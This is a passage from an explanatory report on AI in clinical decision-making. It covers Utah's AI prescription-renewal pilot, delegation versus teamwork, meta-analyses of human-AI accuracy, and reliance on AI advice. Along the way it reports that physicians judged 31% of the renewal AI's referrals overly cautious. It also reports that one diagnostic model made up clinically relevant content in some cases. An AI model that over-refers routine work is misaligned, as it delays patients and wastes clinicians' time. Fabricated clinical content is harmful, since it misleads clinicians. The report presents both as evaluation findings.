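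The state and the company have kept the task narrow. The original list covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs. Under the agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), the company must tell patients they are dealing with AI before handling their request. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and refer any of them to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems.

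The pilot has three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner authorises every renewal, so the AI still has a supporting role. Delegation starts in the second, when the company will check 10% of the AI's decisions. In the third, it will check a random sample. In August 2026, seven months into a pilot planned to last twelve, Doctronic was still in the first phase. The wider experiment has still grown. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October, three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, had pilots in the state, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

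The early results are encouraging but limited. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a clinician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

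Physicians also disagree with each other, and Utah reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. This is a sensible standard, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer could easily miss it too. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

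About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Doctronic's earlier evidence came from urgent care. In a 2025 company study, its AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five cases and a matching treatment plan in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The case for delegation has to be made separately for each task, and a good score in urgent care is weak evidence that the AI can tell when a patient should stop taking a drug.

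The pilot also needs a clear rule on who pays if a renewal harms someone. In the first phase, a practitioner authorises each request, so a licensed person has made the decision, as with any other prescription. In the later phases, pharmacists will still handle each renewal, but physicians will not have reviewed most of them before the patient takes the medicine. The State of Utah lists changes to the terms and conditions "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot, which suggests that the original terms were unclear. It would be wise to resolve any remaining doubt before the second phase begins.

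### Is the test the same as the task?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in reply that a physician was reviewing every refill. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

The American College of Physicians objects that renewing a prescription is often harder than it looks. A patient's symptoms, test results, other medicines or goals may have changed since the last renewal, and a refill request may be a doctor's chance to notice that a disease is getting worse. The College therefore opposes letting AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time and takes responsibility for them.

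This objection is strong because it exposes a gap in what Utah is measuring. Physicians who check the AI's decisions can count the renewals that look wrong on the facts collected, but not the failing kidneys that a doctor might have discovered by asking one more question. However, the objection holds only if doctors ask such questions, and a busy doctor with forty refill requests at the end of the day may not.

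In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to a patient's health record. It compared the benefits of that access with the information clinicians across the country normally have when they renew a prescription. Ordinary practice is the right standard for this purpose. The state later listed stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care among its improvements.

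Defenders of the supporting role make a similar complaint about diagnostic scores. When another study in *Science* tested a language model, the press release said that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected that the model had only produced lists of possible diagnoses as a second opinion, and had not made decisions in real time or managed patients. A more pessimistic study in *JAMA Network Open* found that language models' reasoning was still limited at the stage of initial diagnosis and advised against relying on them without a professional's supervision, according to Science Media Centre Spain.

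Such objections weaken as the evaluations become more like the job. MAI-DxO had to choose its own questions and diagnostic tests, which answers part of Carneiro's complaint, and the Boston study should answer more of it. Someone who objects only that the evaluations are unrealistic should accept delegation once realistic ones support it.

### AI as a teammate

Supporters of assistance and supporters of delegation both assume that each case has one decision-maker, either a person or an AI. On the teammate view, the person and the AI depend on each other throughout the work. Each has knowledge or abilities that the other lacks, and either may speak up, ask a question or pass a task to the other.

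*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) compares this approach with supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine and steps in when something goes wrong. Supervision works well if the supervisor knows roughly what the machine will do and can see when it fails. Both are difficult with foundation models, the general-purpose models behind current AI systems, because they can respond differently to the same request and handle so many kinds of task that nobody can learn all their failings in advance. Drawing on examples from defence and security, Tsamados and colleagues conclude that control comes more from collaboration between people and machines than from exclusive human supervision.

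The claim is that people gain control when AI has tasks of its own, though this may sound like giving it up. An officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by software has the final say, yet may know nothing about each target beyond what is on the list. Suppose the software also warned that its latest image of one building was two years old, and the officer could ask what else the building might be. The officer would then make a much better informed decision with the same authority.

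The officer lacks what researchers on teamwork call situation awareness. The standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. A team has good situation awareness if each member has the awareness their own job requires. Shared situation awareness is narrower, and means that members have the same picture of what more than one of them needs to know.

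Monitoring software on a hospital ward might register that a patient's blood pressure has been falling for an hour, while the night nurse knows that the patient has just had a drug that lowers it. If neither gets the other's information, the software may keep sounding an alarm about an expected effect, and the nurse may learn to ignore it, even on the night the patient is bleeding. They can work together without the nurse knowing how the software works or the software having the patient's life story, but both need the same information about the blood pressure, its likely cause and what should happen to it over the next hour.

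A good AI teammate must also hand work back when necessary. Doctronic's system does this in a simple way when it refers a request to a clinician. Each referral that physicians considered overly cautious took up a clinician's time and made a patient wait. A system that hands back too little is worse, because nobody finds out about the cases it should have passed on.

Experiments are needed to show whether people on such teams really have more control. For example, in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) studied how a team's design affects human control when AI helps decide which patients to treat first in a pandemic.

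### Where the two rivals disagree

Supporters of delegation and supporters of teamwork both want AI to do more than advise, but they disagree about what the human should do. If MAI-DxO proved more accurate than doctors who use it, a supporter of delegation would let it finish the diagnosis and tell the patient, because discussing the case with a doctor would add expense and lead the system to abandon correct answers. A supporter of teamwork would have it work through the case with a doctor, each questioning the other's reasoning. They would consider it reckless to skip that discussion, because an error rate describes past cases, and if a new disease arrives, no doctor will be following the cases closely enough to notice that the diagnoses have stopped making sense.

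Delegation and teamwork also limit the AI's role differently. Utah fixed the AI's task in advance with a list of drugs, which makes it easy to check whether the system stayed within its limits. Teammates divide the work as they go, so they can respond to cases nobody foresaw, but it is harder to establish afterwards who did what. Delegation therefore seems better suited to large numbers of similar cases with a clear right answer, and teamwork to unusual cases in which people and software have different information, so a hospital could reasonably use both.

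Defenders of the supporting role can fairly reply that most of what the teammate view recommends is possible without giving up the human's final say. The software at Penda Health's clinics flags concerns about a clinician's plan without being asked, and the clinician still decides. An assistant can also report that its information is out of date or that it can't handle a case. The remaining disagreement is whether AI may act before a person agrees. That is sometimes justified, as when a fighter aircraft is seconds from hitting the ground, but in a clinic there is usually time to ask.

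They can also object to the word "teammate". Members of a human team share the blame, but an AI cannot lose its licence or pay damages, so the people on the team may have to answer for its share. An AI that takes the initiative also influences what the team discusses and in what order. The recruiting director whose team had to justify any departure from the software's recommendation already felt pressure to follow it, even though that software only gave advice. Supporters of teamwork can answer that people who understand an AI's reasons will find it easier to disagree with it. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the workplace makes it easy to say no to the AI.

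The choice between assistance, delegation and teamwork depends on four questions. Does a person with AI advice perform as well as the AI would alone? Who is responsible when the person and the AI make a mistake together? Does work that depends on empathy require a human? And will a person who has the final say today still have it in practice after years of working with AI?

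## Whether a human with AI advice does as well as AI alone

People with AI advice usually do better than people without it. But on tasks where AI outperforms people, those with AI advice usually do worse than AI alone, so giving a human the final say tends to reduce accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with written cases, pictures and texts. Researchers know much less about whether patients also end up worse off.

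### Two baselines and a common scale

In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, the doctor did better with the software than without it, but worse than the software alone. Researchers who tested only the doctor, with and without the software, would report a gain of five correct diagnoses per 100 patients. If they also tested the software alone, they would report that the doctor using it made five fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients than the software did by itself. The gain is augmentation, and the hospital can use it to decide whether its doctors should have the software. The shortfall is a failure of synergy, the accuracy the hospital gives up by leaving the decision to the doctor.

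Combining many such studies is awkward, because one team counts correct diagnoses, another grades essays and a third times programmers. Researchers therefore convert each result to a standardised effect size, often one called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within the groups:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

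Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation pooled across both groups, and J is a correction slightly below 1, needed because small studies tend to exaggerate differences. Suppose 20 doctors with AI average 75 points, 20 doctors without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is half a standard deviation and J is about 0.98, so g is 0.49. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means that the average doctor with AI does better than about 69% of doctors without it.

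A large g may matter little in practice. If nearly all doctors score between 88 and 90, a gain of one point produces a large g but changes the care of very few patients.

### Results from 420 papers

The most recent broad evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many studies, that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. The October 2026 run drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, plausible range 0.45 to 0.61). But only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, plausible range −0.52 to −0.18).

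To be included, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and in English, and it had to report an original experiment in which people and generative AI worked on a task together. It also had to measure how well people did with and without the AI, and give enough figures to calculate an effect size. It did not have to test the AI alone, and only 54 of the 451 experiments did. The rest, about seven in eight, can't be used to tell whether a person working with the AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

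Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any single workplace. Some of the variation depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. People gained a lot from AI that outperformed them, but not from AI that was weaker than they were. The AI's lead was mostly in decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis, while people and AI did about equally well in creation tasks, such as writing a story. Pairs also did better against both baselines when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Gains over unaided people were larger when the AI gave explanations, and workers hired through online task platforms gained less than other participants.

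These patterns are only hints, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested overlapping features one at a time and did not correct for the number of tests. An experiment that divides the work may also use a better model or more skilled people.

Letting AI read the papers creates a further risk. The agents started from 1,759 records, followed citations until they had 15,495, and kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the full papers. GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers. As what they call a sanity check, the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They then had an auditor from a different model family, Claude Fable 5.1, check 30 more at each stage. The auditor agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, where it disagreed because it could not get the text. It found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample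 size. That is reassuring, but with only 30 papers checked, up to about one paper in ten could still contain errors, and two models may misread the same sentence in the same way.

The loss against the better performer is fairly robust. Leaving out the eight of 54 experiments with unusually extreme results shrinks it to −0.20. The estimated gain over unaided people may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

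### Who is better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), by the same three researchers, had found the same pattern two years earlier, mostly with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. It collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23). There is no good evidence that the problem has grown since then, because the plausible ranges for this loss and the later one of −0.35 overlap widely. The problem has persisted with generative AI, in an almost entirely new set of papers.

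The 2024 results also differed by type of task. Pairs fell short of the better performer by 0.27 in decision tasks but beat it by 0.19 in creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was too large to be explained that way. A creation task such as writing a report may suit a pair because the person can supply the main idea and leave the routine passages to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the AI and the person each made the whole decision.

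For choosing between assistance and delegation, the most useful result is that the pair's performance depended on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), even though people gained more from the advice in these cases. One team found both results using the same experimental design, with pairs outperforming both the person and the AI at naming birds but doing worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews.

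The comparison is slightly unfair to the human-AI team when the person and the AI are closely matched, because picking the higher of their two solo scores afterwards also tends to pick the luckier one. This is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, so the loss applies to AI in a supporting role. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either side alone, but there are far too few results to rule out a loss.

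A hospital that adopts a stronger model can expect its doctors to improve, but they may also fall further behind what the model could do alone. This is an inference from comparing different experiments, since no study in the 2024 analysis followed the same doctors as their software improved. If it is right, each better model weakens the accuracy argument for giving humans the final say, and supporters will have to rely more on other reasons, such as accountability.

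### Doctors with language models

The trial of GPT-4 on written cases described earlier (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) prompted much of the later research. Its 50 physicians scored only 2 points higher with the model than without it. As Sánchez points out, this result rules out a large benefit from the model but not a modest one, because the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with an even wider plausible range of 2 to 30 points.

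Although GPT-4 gave physicians no clear gain in diagnosis, it did help them with patient management. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions with no clear right answer about how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources alone.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better way of working together would also help with diagnosis. They set up a version of GPT-4 to assess a case itself, compare its assessment with the clinician's, and point out where the two agreed and disagreed. Of the seventy clinicians who used it, some saw the AI's opinion first, while others gave their own answers first, with access to ordinary reference sources, and then asked the AI. Graders who did not know where each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the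 evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for the answers they gave before consulting it. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. With either figure, the AI's lead over the assisted clinicians was small enough that it could be due to chance. This is the best result for the supporting role in any of these trials, but it does not show that the clinicians matched the AI, because the AI's score is based on only 30 answers, too few to detect a modest difference.

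The order of the opinions made no clear difference to the overall score. But clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that most affect care.

Newer models have widened the gap in at least one specialty. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult written kidney cases to 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists. An answer counted as correct if it listed the right disease in its top three. Participants without AI were correct in 37.2% of cases, those with GPT-5's suggestions in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%.

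Participants in the AI group answered each case, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their answer, so the researchers could compare answers before and after the suggestion. Of the 178 answers that were wrong at first when GPT-5 was right, participants corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The main problem was therefore underreliance on GPT-5's correct suggestions.

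The size of the benefit is less certain than it looks. Before seeing any suggestions, participants in the AI group were correct in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. The AI group's gain is 32 percentage points over its own first answers, but 20 points over the other group's answers. The difference between the groups' unaided answers may be due to chance, or some participants may have put less effort into a first answer they expected to revise. The group without AI also had no other resources to consult, whereas a doctor in practice would.

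Results were similar for rare diseases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 42 orthopaedic physicians on 40 short descriptions of rare conditions that affect bones, joints or movement. Three of the four language models tested named the right disease in 90% of cases, and the researchers used one of these as the adviser. With its suggestions, intermediate-rank physicians improved from 42% to 69%, and senior physicians from 59% to 83%. But the physicians saw the same cases twice in one day, and no group saw them twice without AI, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the cases again. The cases were also tidied-up descriptions from a disease registry, and these probably suit a model trained on text better than a physician used to examining people.

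| Trial | AI model | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% or 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Li and colleagues, intermediate physicians | One of three equally accurate models | 42% | 69% | 90% |
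| Li and colleagues, senior physicians | The same model | 59% | 83% | 90% |

Scores can't be compared across rows because the first two trials graded whole answers and the other two counted correct diagnoses. Within each row, clinicians with AI advice scored higher than unaided clinicians but lower than the AI alone. The advice closed only about a tenth of the gap between unaided clinicians and the AI in the first trial, and roughly half to four fifths of it in the later ones. None of the trials used the strongest models of late 2026. The agents that compile *AutoAnalysis* run on a newer model than any of these clinicians had.

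Some trials that did not score the AI alone show how much its benefit to clinicians can vary. Bentegeac and colleagues cite one from a lower-middle-income country in which physicians who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% without it. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received the model's standard answer did 5 points better than those without advice, and those given a list of possible diagnoses did 2.5 points better. Either difference could be due to chance. The experiment also tested other formats for the advice, and the format made a large difference to accuracy.

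Reviews of clinical research reach much the same conclusion as the general meta-analyses. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that clinicians often did better with AI than alone, but that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other in sequence. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis limited to language models, describes the evidence as preliminary, highly uncertain and dependent on context.

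### From written cases to patients

A model that outperforms doctors on written cases may lose some of its lead with real patients, because in a written case someone has already gathered the facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of more than 4,600 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. A review that large inevitably includes many models that newer ones have overtaken, but the effect of realism is a good reason not to assume that results on written cases will hold on a ward.

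*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial closer to practice, which used the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists assessed the patients from scans, heart tracings and reports, some with the help of AMIE, an experimental Google system, and some without it. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it, and important omissions in 17.8% and 37.4% respectively. The cardiologists reported that AMIE had made up something likely to matter clinically in 6.5% of cases.

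*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients, who answered only what the doctor asked. The AI assistant listened in, so poor questioning limited its information too. Doctors included the right disease among up to three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave that wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. That difference could be chance, but it would be a serious drawback if real. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

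Neither trial followed what happened to patients. A later randomised trial did, at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, where Korom and colleagues had found fewer clinical errors with AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. They counted how many of the 9,691 enrolled patients had a treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

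Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. These raw figures are misleading because the two groups of officers were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish whether the tool affects how often treatment fails. According to epocrates, detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients because treatment rarely fails.

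The trial did find that officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% and did not follow it at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This is the same underreliance as in the kidney trial, this time in clinics with real patients, though the experts judged from records and may have missed good reasons that an officer never wrote down.

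Another weakness of judging care from notes is that a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two clinics in Nigeria that was designed to avoid this problem. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians, who treated the same patients, then assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This is a much firmer standard than a reviewer's opinion of the notes.

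But even this design compares health workers with and without AI, as do the Kenyan trial and the Swedish mammography trial. The trials that also scored the AI alone used written cases. None of them randomly assigned real patients to an assisted clinician or to AI alone and then compared their health. A hospital would need that comparison to know whether, and how much, giving clinicians the final decision harms patients. The loss of accuracy on written cases is the best available evidence. It is strong enough that people who favor a supporting role for AI should not assume that human involvement makes decisions more accurate, but it is too indirect to show how many patients would do better without a clinician.

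Most research has not tried to answer this question. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, reports that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom looked at outcomes for patients or health systems. Diagnosis can become more accurate without improving anyone's health, for instance if no treatment is available or the treatment would have been the same. A clinician may also help patients in ways a diagnostic score doesn't measure, such as persuading them to take their medicine.

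The people in these experiments were often new to the AI as well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. On average, human-AI pairs who received it did slightly better than the better of the two alone, and pairs who didn't did worse, but neither difference could be distinguished from zero. A radiologist who has used the same software for a year and has seen how its findings turned out may therefore get more from it than most experiments suggest.

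The 2024 meta-analysis also excludes any task that either the person or the AI could not do alone, because its method required a solo score for each. Much of a hospital's work is like that. Before an emergency operation, for example, a doctor may need to feel whether the patient's abdomen is rigid, which a language model cannot do, and to know what is in thirty years of scattered records, which the doctor cannot read in ten minutes. When a decision needs both, neither the doctor nor the AI has a solo score to compare with the pair's.

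## Why the pair loses accuracy and how to recover it

A person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone when they overrule it in the wrong cases. When the two disagree, the person has to judge which is right, and people are only moderately good at that. If the AI is more accurate than the person, it is right in most of their disagreements, so a person who settles more than half of them correctly can still overrule more right answers than wrong ones.

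### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a radiologist and a program each decide whether a scan shows a bleed. The program is right on 85% of scans and the radiologist on 70%. Their errors are independent, which means that a scan that fools one of them is no more likely than any other scan to fool the other. Multiplying the rates gives four groups of scans:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
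|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Radiologist wrong | 25.5% | 4.5% |

With only two possible answers, the radiologist and the program agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If the radiologist keeps every answer the program agrees with, the pair's accuracy depends on how the radiologist settles the other 36% of scans:

joint accuracy = P(both right) + s × P(only AI right) + t × P(only human right)

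Here s is how often the person adopts the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and t is how often they keep their own answer when only they are right. A low s means underreliance and a low t means overreliance. In the example, the pair scores 59.5 + 25.5s + 10.5t.

A radiologist with s and t both at 0.6 scores 81.1%, about 11 points better than working alone but about 4 points worse than the program. To match the program with s still at 0.6, the radiologist would need a t of at least 0.97, which means almost never giving up a correct answer. Even with perfect judgment, the pair could reach only 95.5%, because the radiologist and the program are both wrong on the other 4.5% of scans.

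A radiologist who cannot tell good advice from bad follows the program equally often whether it is right or wrong, so s and t add up to 1. Such a radiologist scores 70% by always ignoring the program, 85% by always following it, and something in between by following it some of the time. To beat the program, the radiologist needs more than a slight ability to tell when it is wrong.

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a faint bleed is hard for both the radiologist and the program to detect. If both were wrong on 10% of scans, the pair's maximum accuracy would fall to 90%. If the radiologist made every error the program made, the maximum would be 85%, and the radiologist could not improve on the program's results.

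A pair can therefore reach higher accuracy when the person and the AI make different mistakes. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces these differences to two sources. The person and the AI may have different information, as when a radiologist has spoken to the patient and the program has only the image. Or they may process the same information differently, as when software detects variations too small for a person to notice. In one of the paper's experiments, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and participants who saw its estimate could also look at a photograph of the house. The pair's estimates were more accurate than those of either alone.

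Hemmer and colleagues also distinguish the gain a pair could achieve from the gain it does achieve. In their hypothetical set of 25 decisions, an AI gets 13 wrong and a person 15, with five errors in common. The person could correct eight of the AI's errors by sticking to their own answer. The other five need an answer that neither had alone, which the pair might find by pooling what they know, at least if there are more than two options. The pair corrects three of the eight and three of the five, but also spoils two decisions that the AI had right. It ends with nine errors, a net reduction of four from the AI's 13, when it could have eliminated all 13.

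### Why it matters who is better

If we swap the two accuracies, so that the radiologist is right on 85% of scans and the program on 70%, the pair still scores 81.1% with s and t both at 0.6. That is worse than the radiologist alone, so a stronger human is not enough to produce a gain.

The gain appears once people lean towards their own answers, as they often do. If s is 0.6 and t is 0.9, the pair scores 84.3% when the program is better, slightly below the program alone. When the radiologist is better, the same values give 88.8%, almost 4 points above the radiologist alone, because leaning towards one's own answer does little harm when that answer is usually right.

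Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a further reason in their 2024 meta-analysis. People who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at judging when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with the experiment on fake hotel reviews and birds mentioned earlier, from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 73% of items in both tasks but told participants it was 90% accurate. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%.

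If human and AI errors were independent, a pair would score 69% on the reviews by settling about 60% of disagreements correctly. For the birds, the same calculation gives about 86% of disagreements settled correctly, but this estimate is rougher because participants chose among ten species rather than two answers. These figures fit the idea that better performers are also better judges of advice. But participants would also have scored 69% on the reviews by following the AI in 78% of disagreements, without being able to tell when it was wrong. Final scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so researchers have to record what people thought before they saw the advice.

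### Why people follow bad advice and reject good advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed this measure of reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They call s "relative AI reliance" and t "relative self-reliance". An older method counts overreliance whenever someone gives a wrong answer after wrong advice, even if they would have given the same wrong answer unaided. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found the two methods about equally common. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so the evidence about professionals is limited.

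People rely too much on AI partly because checking its advice takes work, and they check less when a mistake would matter little. Raees and Papangelis give the example that most people would check an email to their boss, but few would check the mood of a tweet. People also rely on AI more when a task is hard and they know little about it, which is when they are least able to spot its errors. Some follow the AI because they assume it must know better.

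Advice can also stop people from noticing that they don't know an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who saw an AI's answer were less willing to say they didn't know, even though the researchers rewarded accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the experiment does not show whether reliable advice has the same effect.

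People often underrely on AI because they are overconfident. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), in an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. Doctors can underrely on AI too, as in the kidney trial described earlier, where s was only about 0.48.

Professional radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues gained nothing on average from an AI's predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recounts that they gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If a program flags a bleed because of the same smudge that made the radiologist suspect one, its prediction adds little evidence, but the radiologist may treat it as independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake mathematically.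 Extra information never makes a perfectly rational decision-maker worse off on average, but it can do so for someone who ignores the overlap.

The two errors need opposite corrections. A campaign to make doctors more sceptical of AI would help those who overrely on it but harm those who already reject too much good advice. Changing general trust in the AI is a poor remedy for the same reason, since more trust tends to raise s and lower t.

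### What explanations and confidence scores do

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant average effect from having the AI explain its advice or state how sure it was, though designers have often hoped that these would help people judge the advice better. This is most likely because explanations and confidence statements often make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to see.

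*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows this pattern. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance on the AI by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to adopt correct advice when explanations used examples than when they pointed to important features. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answer than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise.

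An explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI can still improve accuracy if the AI is better than they are. In the worked example, following the AI 10 percentage points more often when the two disagree, whether it is right or wrong, adds 1.5 points to the pair's score. This may partly explain why the October 2026 update found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave explanations. Such a gain does not prove understanding, and persuasion alone cannot make the pair more accurate than the AI.

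According to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. When a program marks the suspicious spot on a scan, the radiologist can check that spot, but a fluent paragraph about why bleeds are dangerous gives the radiologist nothing to check.

The radiology experiment mentioned earlier, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, is the strongest evidence that the format of advice matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and randomly assigned them to work without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning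 scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the ranked list.

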